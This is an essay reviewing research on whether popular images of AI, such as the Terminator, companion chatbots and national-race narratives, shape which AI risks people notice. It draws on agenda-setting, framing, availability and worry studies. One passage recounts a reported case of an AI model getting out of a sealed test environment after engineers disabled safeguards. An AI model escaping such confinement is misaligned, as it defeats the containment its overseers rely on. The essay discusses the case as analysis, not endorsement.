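# Whether popular images of AI determine which AI risks publics and policymakers notice

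## AI imaginaries and what it means to notice a risk

People can associate different dangers with the same chatbot, depending on what they imagine it to be. A chatbot such as ChatGPT is a computer program that answers typed questions in ordinary language. Some people see it as an early, still harmless version of a machine that will one day rule over them, and the danger they think of is revolt. Others see a friend and think of a betrayed confidence or bad advice. A trade minister may see a national asset that a rival country must not perfect first, and think of defeat by a foreign competitor.

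Scholars of technology call a picture of this sort a "sociotechnical imaginary," or "imaginary" for short, when a whole society shares it and that society's institutions support it. Critics of the best-known imaginaries of artificial intelligence (AI) say that each draws attention to some risks and away from others. This causal claim is contested. An imaginary has a "filtering effect" if it changes which risks people notice or how much weight they give them.

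Four kinds of danger recur in the dispute. Everyday harms are the damage AI systems already do in ordinary use, such as discrimination, surveillance, misinformation and lost work. Dependence means relying on a system so heavily, whether emotionally or practically, that the user can hardly do without it. Concentration of power means that a few companies or governments gain power over everyone else by controlling the technology. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems, whether this happens suddenly or gradually. At the extreme, it becomes an existential risk, which is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

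### What a sociotechnical imaginary is

The concept comes from research on nuclear power. Jasanoff and Kim (2009), in *Containing the Atom*, compared how the United States and South Korea developed and regulated it. The American state presented itself as the responsible regulator of a technology that could get out of control and needed "containment". In South Korea the dominant idea was "atoms for development", which the state built into its scientific and political practice. The two countries responded very differently to the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl and to the spread of the anti-nuclear movement, and Jasanoff and Kim trace the difference to the two imaginaries. The case resembles the AI question because the same accidents were news in both countries. But the two countries differed in many other ways. South Korea was under authoritarian rule at the time of both accidents,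 which could by itself explain much of its government's calm response.

The concept of sociotechnical imaginaries applied to nations in 2009. In 2015 Jasanoff redefined them as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" that people think science and technology can bring about. Hendriks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne, in *Shaping the future*, a 2025 review of 306 papers on the subject, say the revision extended the concept from nation-states to companies, social movements and professional societies. According to *Frequently Asked Questions about Sociotechnical Imaginaries*, a guide from Harvard's Program on Science, Technology and Society, a person's vision becomes an imaginary only when it takes hold in other minds and people start working to make it real.

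Jasanoff left room for counting *The Terminator* as an imaginary, despite the word "desirable". An essay on the blog of CASTAC (2024), a group of anthropologists of technology, quotes wording of hers that includes "resistance against the undesirable". There are also precedents in the Harvard programme's *Methodological Pointers*, which names *Frankenstein*, still a source of words for new fears ("Frankenfoods"), and *Godzilla*, which helped to define how people pictured nuclear catastrophe after the war.

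Narratives, metaphors and frames are narrower than imaginaries, although writers often treat all these words as synonyms. In the rivalry between the United States and China, for example, "AI is the new nuclear weapon" is a metaphor. A story in which one country builds it first and dictates terms to the others is a narrative. A news report that presents chip exports as a security matter, and so draws attention away from trade, uses a frame. The imaginary is the settled expectation behind all of these, backed by ministries and budgets. In a chapter of *Negotiating the future of AI* written with Christian Katzenbach and Mike Schäfer, Richter (2026) treats this commitment of resources as the mark of an imaginary. States and other powerful actors put money and effort into realising the future in question, or preventing it. The chapter cites a comparison of AI policy in which the narratives of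 the US, China, France and Germany were remarkably alike while their imaginaries differed strikingly. Metaphors require no such commitment. *Language of algorithms* (2025), drawing on the sociologist Sally Wyatt, describes them as more flexible than imaginaries and available to everyone. The Harvard programme's *The Sociotechnical Imaginaries Project* describes imaginaries as less explicit than frames, less tied to one issue and less directed at a goal.

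Including institutions in the definition makes it hard to test. If government spending is part of an imaginary, then finding that governments spend money on the dangers their imaginary contains tells us nothing new. A fair test has to separate the picture from the response to it. Experimenters can do that only with smaller things, such as a film clip, a news story or a metaphor, because they cannot randomly assign respondents to different societies. Surveys have a related problem, since, as *Conditional Values* (2026) points out, one broad question about whether AI is good or bad for humanity cannot recover a complete imaginary.

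### Three pictures of AI

The menace imaginary is the picture of AI as a hostile machine that turns on humanity. In its best-known form, *The Terminator* (1984), a military computer starts a nuclear war and then hunts the survivors with robots. *Strong and weak AI narratives* (Bory, Natale and Katzenbach, 2024) cites research that attributes a 2013 shift in US military policy on autonomous systems to stories from the *Terminator* and *Alien* films. It also cites the open letter of March 2023 in which the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models and raised the prospect of "nonhuman minds" that might replace people. The letter only partly matches the film, because a mind could replace people without being hostile to them.

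In the companion imaginary, AI is a friend, partner or helpful assistant that serves its user. The obvious fictional example is *Her* (2013), a film about a lonely man who falls in love with his computer's operating system. Companies sell a milder version of this image when they give a voice assistant a human name, as Amazon did with Alexa. Replika, a chatbot that its maker offers as a companion, comes close to the film's version.

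The progress imaginary is the picture of AI as an unstoppable source of prosperity or national strength, to which society must adapt. One version presents AI as a race between states. China's 2017 AI plan set out to spread AI throughout society, and the White House's 2018 AI summit promised a technological revolution and vast new wealth for American workers. The other version presents AI as a source of abundance. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) examines two essays from the autumn of 2024, *The Intelligence Age* by Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, and *Machines of Loving Grace* by Dario Amodei, head of its competitor Anthropic. Altman foresaw a leap in prosperity, and Amodei imagined the defeat of most diseases and a doubled human lifespan. In Barkett's reading, both men treat the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI as capable as people across the board) as the next stage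 of history, and both make their own companies seem indispensable to it. This close reading of two texts is evidence of the vision the companies presented, and Barkett is clear that it cannot show how readers responded.

Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked Americans in twelve monthly rounds between May 2023 and August 2024 to complete the phrase "AI is like", and sorted 11,790 usable answers into twenty clusters. The most common were a tool (10%), a brain (10%) and a search engine (9%). Assistants made up 8% and friends 2%, and both became more frequent over the period. Robots also made up 8% and became more frequent, but that cluster includes harmless robots as well as the Terminator, so the share of people who pictured a killer must be smaller. The team's software also scored the metaphors for warmth, and the average rose by 41%, but the scoring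 is rough (it rated "Shoddy thief" as warm and "Like an imaginary friend" as cold). The question asked for a metaphor for how AI *works*, so someone who fears killer machines might still answer "a calculator". The study is decent evidence that the companion picture was becoming more common in America, and weaker evidence that the menace picture was rare.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) interprets the present disagreement about AI partly as a contest between rival imaginaries. One person can hold two of them, fearing Skynet but also asking a chatbot for comfort.

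### Strong and weak AI narratives

Bory and colleagues instead divide AI narratives into strong and weak. A strong narrative portrays AI as having human or superhuman faculties, such as a chatbot that has become conscious or a superintelligence that escapes control. A weak narrative deals with what existing systems do in particular domains, such as a translation program or a face-recognition camera. The labels describe the AI in the story, not how persuasive the story is. Bory and colleagues suspect that weak narratives matter more to users because they concern systems that people encounter.

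Whether a narrative is weak or strong doesn't depend on whether it is fact or fiction, or on whether the AI is hostile or friendly. Steven Soderbergh's thriller *Kimi* (2022) is fiction, but its narrative is weak because the plot is built on a voice assistant and surveillance. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, became convinced that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient. His story was reported as news and is clearly a strong narrative, yet he described the model as a sweet kid who wanted to help the world.

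Bory and colleagues find strong narratives in the opening pages of policy documents and weak ones in the rules. A draft report from a European Parliament committee described AI as a fifth element alongside the four classical ones. The European Union's AI Act of 2024, by contrast, lists high-risk areas such as biometrics, education, access to public services and border control. Tucker (2025), in *WHO and artificial intelligence*, found a similar pattern in eight World Health Organization reports on future trends. Strong narratives were rare and appeared only in introductions, to justify the urgency of the exercise. The match is only suggestive, because a health agency has its own reasons to write about X-ray software rather than superintelligence.

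Bory and colleagues' scheme assumed that every existing AI system was narrow, or confined to a single domain, which is no longer true. General-purpose models now work across many domains, and an account of what they do in practice may be about discrimination or loss of control, so "weak narrative" does not mean the same thing as "everyday harms".

### Four senses of noticing

"Noticing" a risk can mean being able to imagine it, thinking it likely, ranking it above other concerns, or acting on it. Much of the disagreement about AI images comes from people switching between these meanings.

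People can imagine an AI risk without expecting it, giving it priority or acting on it. A filmgoer can picture Skynet in detail without expecting anything like it. Barkett finds that Altman and Amodei both concede real risks but present them within an optimistic overall view. A reader who adopted that view could imagine the dangers, and might even think them likely, but would still rank them below the benefits. Vivid images do not guarantee action either. *AI is Like…*, the Institute for Law & AI's survey of 55 analogies for AI, relays an argument that emphasizing gruesome injuries helped the campaigns to ban blinding lasers and antipersonnel mines but has done less for the campaign against "killer robots", the cause *The Terminator* should help most. Conversely, the European Union has legislated on biometrics and border control, although no film image of either is nearly as famous as the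 Terminator.

A finding about one sense of noticing a risk does not carry over to another. A survey experiment, in which researchers show different material to randomly chosen groups and compare their answers, typically measures what people think is likely or important a few minutes after seeing the material, not what a parliament does in the following year.

The people who notice risks also differ. "Publics" are those who meet AI as users, workers, readers and voters but hold no office that lets them regulate it. The term is plural because these people vary, even within one country. Cheng and colleagues found that women, older people and people of colour were more inclined than other Americans to describe AI in human terms. "Policymakers" are legislators, ministers, regulators and the officials of bodies such as the European Union. Hearings, budgets and statutes record what policymakers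 attend to, whereas researchers mostly have to ask citizens what they notice. Executives like Altman belong to neither group but supply images of AI to both.

### Determining attention or tilting it

The claim that imaginaries filter risks has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, imaginaries determine attention, and people do not notice a danger that the picture leaves out. Odell and McCarthy (2017) come close to this in *The stories we tell about technology* when they write that narratives "can determine what is salient", that is, what is prominent in people's minds. Barkett goes further and holds that an established imaginary removes the alternatives from view, so that nobody needs to argue against developing AI more slowly or governing it differently because these options never come up. In the weak version, imaginaries only influence attention. Some risks get more of it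 than they otherwise would and others less, but events, interests and personal experience still account for much of what people notice.

*The Mirror and the Black Box* (2026) argues that metaphors for AI highlight some features and hide others, and so affect whether people guard against its risks. That is compatible with images determining which risks people notice or only influencing it. A 2011 experiment on crime illustrates the weaker effect. According to the Institute for Law & AI's summary, participants who read about crime as a "beast" recommended law-and-order measures, while those who read about it as a "virus" put more emphasis on public-health-style remedies. Most participants in both groups favored law and order, but the majority was smaller in the "virus" group.

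The strong claim is easier to refute than the weak one. It fails if enough people hold a picture of AI and still name, without prompting, dangers that the picture omits. Cheng and colleagues sorted one such answer under AI as a force that will shape the future, though the respondent called AI a fad that would mostly serve data security violations by companies "that already make too much money". One answer doesn't refute the strong claim, but many like it would be hard to reconcile with it. The weak claim is nearly bound to be true, because almost any picture affects somebody a little. What matters is how large the effect is, how long it lasts and which sense of noticing it involves. A two-point shift in a survey that disappeared within a week would satisfy the weak claim but change nothing in a legislature.

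## How a shared picture could hide a risk

Critics of AI images often skip the steps by which a film about killer robots could leave a voter uninterested in a biased hiring program. Researchers who studied news, judgement and risk described the most likely steps decades before ChatGPT, but they were writing about elections, epidemics, nuclear plants and harvests, so applying each theory to AI requires a further inference. The theories also contradict one another in places, which is useful because the claim that popular images hide some risks can be tested only if some possible findings would count against it.

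### Topics that the news repeats

Agenda-setting is the influence of media or other actors on which issues people and governments treat as important. The idea got its name from a small study by Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw, *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972). During the 1968 American presidential campaign, they asked 100 uncommitted registered voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, what concerned them most, regardless of what politicians were saying, and ranked the issues by the answers. They also measured how much space and time the newspapers, magazines and television news that reached the town gave to the same issues. They reported a correlation of 0.967 between the voters' priorities and the emphasis in major news items, where 1 would be a perfect match.

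The figure is less impressive than it looks because it rests on a handful of issues and doesn't show whether editors influenced readers. Editors may have covered what their readers already worried about, or both may have been reacting to the war in Vietnam. Later researchers studied longer periods and mostly found correlations of 0.5 or more. Across the 1960s, coverage in news magazines correlated at 0.78 with the problems Americans told Gallup were the country's most important. Disagreement over whether coverage shaped public concern or followed it prompted the experiments in *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News* (1982), in which people who watched newscasts edited to feature a particular problem came to think it more important. Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004) reviewed scores of studies and call the evidence mixed but supportive on the whole,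 especially for issues that most people never experience directly, such as foreign policy.

Applied to AI, the theory predicts that the public will become more concerned about the dangers the news repeats. The effect should be largest for dangers people don't encounter directly, such as a military system that escapes control, and small for wrong answers from a chatbot, which users can discover themselves. The prediction fails if concern regularly rises before coverage does, or if a large surge in coverage does not change how the public ranks its concerns. Even if the prediction holds, it would not establish a filtering effect, because agenda-setting concerns topics, and newspapers could make AI catastrophe a leading topic without anyone having the Terminator in mind. A critic of the menace imaginary also has to show that the image influenced which stories editors chose.

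### Causes and remedies that a story supplies

Framing means presenting an issue so that some of its causes, harms and remedies stand out and others recede. De Vreese and Lecheler point out in *Framing Theory* that the field has no agreed definition. In the best-known one, from Entman's *Framing* (1993), a communicator selects some aspects of reality and makes them more salient, meaning more noticeable, meaningful or memorable. A complete frame defines a problem, identifies its cause, passes a moral judgement and recommends a remedy. Entman's example is American news coverage of foreign affairs during the Cold War, which presented civil wars as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, atheistic aggression as the moral charge, and American support for the other side as the remedy.

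In the menace imaginary, the problem is a revolt, the cause is the machine's own will, the moral judgment is that the machine is evil, and the remedy is to destroy it or never build it. A lending program that turns down too many black applicants does not fit this pattern. It has no will, the party at fault may be a bank, and the remedy may be an audit. Someone who knows only the menace imaginary might hear about the program and not think of it as an AI danger.

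Entman thinks what a frame omits can matter as much as what it includes. In the American debate before the Gulf War of 1991, the news presented two options, war soon or sanctions with war probably later. Negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait was outside the frame, so journalists did not treat it as newsworthy. As a result, it won few supporters, and politicians felt no pressure to bring it up. Barkett describes the same kind of loop in complaining that, under the progress imaginary, slower AI development never comes up as an option.

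Entman's main experimental evidence is weaker on this point than he suggests. In an experiment he retells, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When people were told that one programme would certainly save 200, 72% preferred it to a gamble with the same average outcome. When they were told that 400 would certainly die under that programme, only 22% preferred it. Both groups had the same facts, since saving 200 of 600 means that 400 die. The experiment shows that wording can reverse a choice, but not that people stop considering a danger when a story leaves it out, which Entman presents as a logical consequence. A survey he cites comes closer to showing this. A majority supported the rights of people with AIDS when the question stressed civil liberties, and a majority supported mandatory testing when it stressed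 public health.

Writers can also make an idea salient by attaching it to a familiar symbol. Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute recalls, in MIT Media Lab's *How new science fiction could help us improve AI*, that every article about the institute's early work on AI risk "had a Terminator in it". The picture suggests a malevolent machine even if the article doesn't mention one. But Entman warns against inferring influence from the mere presence of a frame, because readers interpret a text through ideas they already hold. Counting Terminators in newspapers can therefore show how newspapers present AI risk, but not whether the image influenced readers.

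Researchers could test this directly by giving two groups the same article, one with the robot and one without, and asking both to name dangers of AI and propose remedies. If the people who saw the robot mention discrimination and ask for audits as often as those who didn't, the framing argument fails for that image.

### Examples that come easily to mind

Availability is the tendency to judge an event more likely when examples of it come easily to mind. In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) regard it as a sensible shortcut because common things are usually easier to recall, but it misleads when something other than frequency makes the examples memorable. In one of their experiments, people listened to a list of 39 names, 19 of famous people of one sex and 20 of less famous people of the other. Of the 99 listeners who judged which sex had more names on the list, 80 wrongly chose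 the one with the famous names. Other listeners recalled an average of 12.3 of the famous names and 8.4 of the less famous ones.

People make similar mistakes about real dangers. Read the Sequences' *Availability* describes a 1978 study in which subjects thought homicide killed more people than suicide, though suicide was twice as common.

An AI catastrophe has no known frequency for people to misjudge, so the last part of Tversky and Kahneman's paper, on unique events, is more relevant here. They suggest that people judge such an event by trying to construct a story that leads to it from the present. The event seems probable if one compelling story comes to mind, and impossible or very unlikely if no reasonable story does. They add that one such story may keep people from thinking of others, particularly those that end differently. This is close to a description of the filtering effect.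 Someone with Skynet in mind would overestimate the chance of a revolt and have trouble imagining that people might lose control by handing decisions, one at a time, to software that works well.

Tversky and Kahneman did not test whether a shared picture can hide a risk. Their ten experiments dealt with words, names and diagrams, and they call their discussion of unique events partly speculative. They give the example of a film about an accident that starts a nuclear war, but they support it only by saying that many readers "must have noticed" such a war seeming more likely afterwards.

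In *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*, the political scientist Daniel Drezner argues that experts and citizens alike draw on fiction because history contains few events that threatened to end the world, and fewer still that came from a new technology. One of his cases is the investor Ian Hogarth, who referred to *Jurassic Park* when warning about "God-like AI". Hogarth also compared AI to "gain-of-function" research, in which biologists give a pathogen new abilities, and Drezner considers that the best real-world comparison he has seen. He is surprised that people don't mention the Terminator more often.

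If Drezner's explanation is right, fiction should strongly influence judgements about loss of control but have little effect on judgements about discrimination, surveillance and lost work, because those harms have long histories and most people know somebody who has experienced one. Fiction's influence should also shrink as real incidents accumulate and give people something else to remember. If people who had just seen a vivid film about an AI revolt rated such a revolt no more likely than people who had watched something else, that would weaken the availability argument. The stronger claim, that the vivid story blocks others, would fail if the film's viewers could still list as many different dangers as the other group.

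### Fears that spread and fears that fade

In *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988), Kasperson, Renn and colleagues tried to explain why some risks that experts consider minor cause an uproar. They compared society to a stereo receiver. News of an accident or a discovery passes through a series of "stations", including scientists, public agencies, journalists, activists and friends. Each drops part of the message, strengthens or weakens the rest, and passes it on. The public's response also depends on the amount of information, disputes among experts, dramatic presentation and symbols such as the mushroom cloud. On this account, a picture of the Terminator beside a news story about AI would make the risk seem greater.

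The consequences then spread outwards. When Switzerland recalled 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or because of bacterial contamination, French producers of the same cheese were pleased at first, but then worldwide consumption fell by more than a quarter, including consumption of the French cheese. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 was unlikely to kill anyone, according to Kasperson and colleagues, yet it brought stricter regulation and more opposition to nuclear power. They think it may even have made people more worried about chemical factories and genetic engineering.

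This implies that one fear about AI should raise others. A report that a laboratory had lost control of a system would make people more anxious about face recognition and companion chatbots. The reason is what Kasperson and colleagues call signal value. People treat a small accident in a technology they don't understand as a sign that the managers don't understand it either, and expect worse. *Incorporating structural models into research on the social amplification of risk* (Burns, Slovic and colleagues, 1993) tested parts of the theory and found that public response appeared to depend on whether people blamed incompetent managers and saw the event as a sign of future risk. If the same holds for AI, a story about a careless company should cause more alarm about other AI products than a story about one uniquely evil machine.

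Society can also play down serious risks. In 1988 Kasperson and colleagues gave radon in houses, smoking and driving without a seat belt as examples that drew little public interest. They also described a case in which public worry about some routes of exposure led officials to neglect another. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency was assessing ethylene dibromide, a chemical that farmers used to fumigate soil and grain. The agency concentrated on contaminated food and groundwater because Americans were very worried about them. It knew that leaded petrol also released significant amounts of the chemical into the air, but politicians, journalists and the public heard about tainted food and water. An agency would repeat this mistake if it tested AI models for sabotage because legislators feared sabotage, but never examined how the same models affected lonely users.

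The theory's weakness is that it can explain almost any outcome, since a rise in concern counts as society amplifying the risk and a fall counts as society attenuating it. Kasperson and colleagues called their work a "fledgling conceptual framework" and left open whether it would ever predict particular reactions. It becomes testable for AI only when someone commits to the claim that fear of one AI danger spreads to others. That claim would be wrong if concern about loss of control rose sharply while concern about the other dangers stayed flat or fell.

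### A limited supply of worry

In a paper on why global warming frightened so few people, the psychologist Elke Weber (2006) cautioned against simply making it scarier, because people seem to have a limited capacity for worry, and a new fear may make them worry less about an old one. She credited the idea, which became known as the "finite pool of worry", to a 1991 paper by Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer.

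Weber's main evidence was an experiment in which Argentine farmers faced the same crop decisions in two scenarios and rated their worries from 0 to 10. The second scenario added a forecast of bad weather for the coming season. Worry about the climate rose, but worry about Argentine politics fell, although nothing political had changed. Within each scenario, farmers who worried more about politics also tended to worry less about climate (correlations of −0.50 and −0.47). Those correlations are weaker evidence than the drop in political worry, since farmers differ in many ways that could make one worry more about politics and another more about weather. Weber also thought that Americans had become less concerned about the environment and civil liberties after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

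The AI version of this idea is the distraction hypothesis, the claim that attention to catastrophic AI risk reduces attention to AI's present harms. Before AI became a public issue, the best natural test of the general idea was the arrival of Covid-19 among people who already worried about the climate.

Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and in June 2020, three months into a strict lockdown. Three of the four measures of how serious they thought climate change was showed no significant change. The fourth, about the threat to "you and your family", fell by a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. Fifty-five percent called climate change a bigger threat to the world's future than Covid-19, and 33% said the reverse. Whitmarsh had earlier found that the 2008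 recession displaced concern about the climate, so she had no obvious interest in finding this result. But climate strikes and Australian wildfires also took place between the two surveys, and they could have sustained concern that the pandemic would otherwise have lowered.

Weber herself took part in a larger study, *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023), which followed surveys, Twitter and news in the United States, Italy and China. As attention to Covid-19 and worry about it increased, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not. The researchers concluded that people may have a finite pool of attention, but found only limited evidence for a finite pool of worry. *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2020), an earlier presentation of the project, drew on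 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. In it, worry about the virus went together with more worry about climate change and terrorism, as Kasperson and colleagues would have expected.

The same presentation reports that on Twitter and in the news, attention to Covid-19 went with less attention to terrorism but more to unemployment, which the pandemic was causing. Attention seems to have moved from unrelated problems to related ones. Loss of control and algorithmic discrimination may be related in this sense. They involve the same technology and often the same companies and regulators, so news of one could easily lead a reporter to the other. If so, the distraction that critics fear need not occur, even if attention is limited.

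Other results are less consistent. *The Effect of Coronavirus Exposure on CEO Perceptions of Climate Change* reports that the pandemic changed executives' beliefs about the climate mainly because they feared another global crisis. This conclusion rests largely on comparing how strongly they agreed with two statements, which is weak evidence about causes. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a 2025 review, calls the evidence on the finite pool of worry mixed and cites studies in which worry about the climate fell during the pandemic and during armed conflicts. On balance, the evidence that risks compete for attention is better than the evidence that they compete for worry.

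### When two theories forecast opposite things

Suppose an AI system escapes its developers' control for a day and newspapers cover it for a month. If attention is limited, people will read, post and talk less about biased hiring programs during that month. If fear spreads, they will worry more about those programs, because AI companies now look incompetent. Both could happen at once, as in the Covid-19 data, because reading about a danger and worrying about it are different ways of noticing it.

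Displacement and amplification predict opposite results on the same measure. Researchers could ask people before and after the incident how concerned they are about discrimination by AI. A fall in concern would support displacement, and a rise would support amplification. No change would count against both, at least for an incident of that size, unless the two effects cancelled out. The researchers have to choose the measure in advance. Otherwise a critic of catastrophe talk can point to the missing articles, a defender can point to the extra worry, and neither will have to revise their view.

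### Why shares and totals both mislead

Most arguments about distraction rely on counts of articles, which are easy to misread. For example, newspapers might publish 1,000 articles on AI risk in one year, 800 about everyday harms and 200 about catastrophe. A few years later they might publish 4,000, with 2,400 about everyday harms and 1,600 about catastrophe. The share about everyday harms would have fallen from 80% to 60%, even though the number of those articles had tripled.

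Neither everyday harms' falling share of coverage nor their record number of articles settles the dispute over whether catastrophe stories crowded them out. Crowding out means that everyday harms received less coverage than they would have if catastrophe coverage had stayed at 200 articles, and the data don't include that hypothetical number. If it is 3,200, because AI products were spreading fast and hurting more people, the catastrophe stories displaced 800 articles about everyday harms, even though coverage of those harms tripled. If it is 1,600, the catastrophe stories led to 800 extra articles, perhaps because editors hired AI reporters who then looked into other things, even though everyday harms' share fell. If it is 2,400, the catastrophe stories made no difference. The observed article counts are the same in all three cases.

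A falling share of articles on everyday harms does matter to a reader whose time is fixed. Someone who reads ten articles on AI risk a year, picked at random, would now read six on everyday harms instead of eight. But someone who now reads twenty because their interest grew with the news would read twelve, up from eight. Similarly, a parliamentary committee would hear less about everyday harms if it held the same number of hearings on AI as before, but could hear more if it added new ones.

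British tweets collected by Evensen and colleagues illustrate the problem. Tweets containing "climate" fell from 0.145% of the total before the pandemic to 0.064% during it. Tweets containing "covid" made up only about 1.5% of the total, too few to dilute the climate share that much. Unless people in Britain were posting more than twice as much as before, the number of climate tweets fell too. But the earlier period included the school strikes and the Extinction Rebellion protests, and some of the drop might have happened because lockdown left no marches to post about.

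To estimate the missing number for AI, researchers could compare countries or newspapers that gave catastrophe very different amounts of space. They could also study the weeks around a sudden burst of catastrophe news, if its timing was unrelated to everyday harms. An open letter or a film release might qualify, but the launch of a powerful new chatbot would not, because it gives reporters reasons to write about both catastrophe and everyday harms.

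## The case that the Terminator image crowds out everyday harms

The distraction hypothesis is older than ChatGPT. In October 2016 the White House published a report on the future of AI, after four workshops that Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI, and the law professor Ryan Calo had helped to organise. The same week, in the *Nature* article *There is a blind spot in AI research*, Crawford and Calo (2016) complained that hypothetical scenarios had come to dominate public debate about AI, above all the possibility that a highly intelligent machine would rule or destroy humanity. Doctors, judges, lenders and employers were already using AI systems, and there was no agreed method for assessing how those systems affected people over time.

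The harms they had in mind were undramatic. A 2013 study found that Google searches for first names common among black people were 25% more likely to bring up ads for a criminal-records search service than searches for names common among white people. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that software American judges used to estimate the risk of reoffending wrongly flagged black defendants almost twice as often as white defendants. In Chicago an algorithm identified people likely to be involved in a shooting. A study found that it made the police more likely to target those people but did not reduce crime.

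Besides the killer robot, Crawford and Calo objected to the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which someone must choose whether a runaway trolley kills one person or five. They said that commentators who applied it to driverless cars overlooked congestion, jobs and whether the money would be better spent on public transport. They gave no count of articles, grants or hearings to show that such hypotheticals dominated, and the harms they cited had come to light because some journalists and academics were already looking.

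The argument reached a much larger audience in the spring of 2023. When the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton left Google that May and began warning about AI, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), both professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, replied that people should recognise when "sci-fi is dressed up as science" and attend to the problems of today. Later that month, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In June *Nature* responded with an editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, which contrasted "fearmongering narratives" with serious discussion of actual risks. The philosopher Huw Price (2024) quotes and attacks that passage in *Big bang, low bar*.

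In *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* (2023), Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute and the linguist Emily Bender focus on the people AI already harms. They list wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft by software that manages workers. They also call the danger of rogue machines a fantasy, partly on the grounds that language models could not reason. Later models have made that judgement outdated, but the harms they list, such as arrests based on false matches, occur whether or not the software can reason.

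The latest round of this argument came in autumn 2026, after a resignation at Anthropic set off new coverage about extinction. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) asked why fraud, sexual images of children, breaches of copyright and political deepfakes were not the reason for urgent legislation. Three weeks later, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he blamed popular images more directly, arguing that the AI industry had set the terms of the debate by drawing on a long cultural history of stories about intelligent machines.

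Ball also thinks that such stories put the blame in the wrong place. Journalists reported that an OpenAI model "went rogue" when it got out of a sealed test environment. Ball cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who says the engineers had turned off the usual safeguards and accidentally left the model a route to the internet. His point about blame is harder to answer than the complaint about the amount of coverage, because the same incident can be reported as a rogue model or as an engineering mistake, and only the second version leads readers to ask about the company's security. But the incident also counts against Ball's title, because a model getting out of confinement is a small, real instance of the kind of event he calls a fantasy, even if careless engineers made it possible.

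### The argument step by step

Most of these authors were writing short opinion pieces and left some steps unstated. Written out in full, the argument is roughly this:

1. The menace imaginary is vivid and familiar, so people easily grasp and repeat stories about AI catastrophe.
2. Attention and money for dealing with AI's dangers are limited.
3. Catastrophe takes a larger share of both than it deserves.
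4. Much of that share would otherwise go to everyday harms.
5. Therefore the people whom AI systems harm now get less help than they would if others talked less about catastrophe.

Few people doubt that the Terminator image is familiar. CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from a Washington think tank, traces it to the films that followed the atomic bombs of 1945, such as *The Day the Earth Stood Still*, which taught audiences that uncontrolled science endangers humanity. It is less certain that the image lies behind warnings about AI. Some critics name the image, as when Scientific American's *AI Is an Existential Threat* blames anxieties about Skynet for obscuring the slow loss of human judgement and skill. Most, however, attack talk of extinction in general, which need not involve a hostile machine. Writing in Undark after the 2023 statement, Calo described one scenario in which a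 conscious AI sets out to eradicate people and another in which people hand AI control over infrastructure, defence and markets and a run of unlikely events then destroys civilisation. If warnings of the second kind displaced news about discrimination, the Terminator image would not be the cause.

Calo also states the premise about scarcity most plainly, writing that "money and attention are finite". He points out that the signatories conceded this by asking for extinction risk to be a "priority". The premise certainly holds for a ministry's budget in one year, but less clearly for public attention over several years, since the total can grow.

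Researchers can measure what share of articles or grants concerns catastrophic AI risks, but deciding whether that share is too large also requires a judgment about how much attention those risks deserve.

The conclusion depends on the fourth premise, which is wholly empirical. The scarcity of attention doesn't establish it, though it may seem to, which is perhaps why the critics seldom defend it. Without the extinction statement, the journalists who covered it might have written about phones instead of AI's everyday harms. BMJ's *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024) suggests that warnings of catastrophe could also do damage by making other dangers look trifling: "Why worry about algorithmic bias when we face a robot apocalypse?" Readers could then care less about biased software even if newspapers covered it as much as before. Testing this requires asking people about present harms after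 they read a catastrophe warning, as Hoes and Gilardi did in a survey experiment.

Even if attention did shift away from everyday harms, the people now suffering them would lose out only if legislators, companies or donors would have acted had the attention stayed. Whether they would have is also an empirical question, and it is harder to establish than anything else in the argument.

### Eighty-one papers and twenty-five experts

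The most systematic study on the critics' side is *AI going rogue?*, a literature review by Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026). In September 2024 they searched Scopus and Web of Science for work that linked AI to existential or catastrophic risk, human extinction or loss of control. They narrowed the 233 hits to 81 papers by removing duplicates and then screening abstracts and full texts. At least two of the three authors read each of the 81 papers, using a common coding sheet to record how it defined AI, how it estimated the timing and likelihood of a catastrophe, and which social and material conditions it took into account.

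Many of the papers defined AI through a contest with humans, and many tied loss of control to consciousness, sentience or self-awareness, often without any evidence that a machine could have them. One paper predicted that AI would develop motives as it became aware of its own mortality, and another proposed humanoid robots as "heirs" to a humanity that might die out. Numerical estimates of dates and probabilities were very common, but almost none of the papers discussed the chips, investment, ownership or politics on which any future AI depends. Bareis and colleagues concluded that these futures were closer to "wishful worries" than to plausible scenarios that policymakers must put first. They borrow the phrase to describe problems it would be nice to have.

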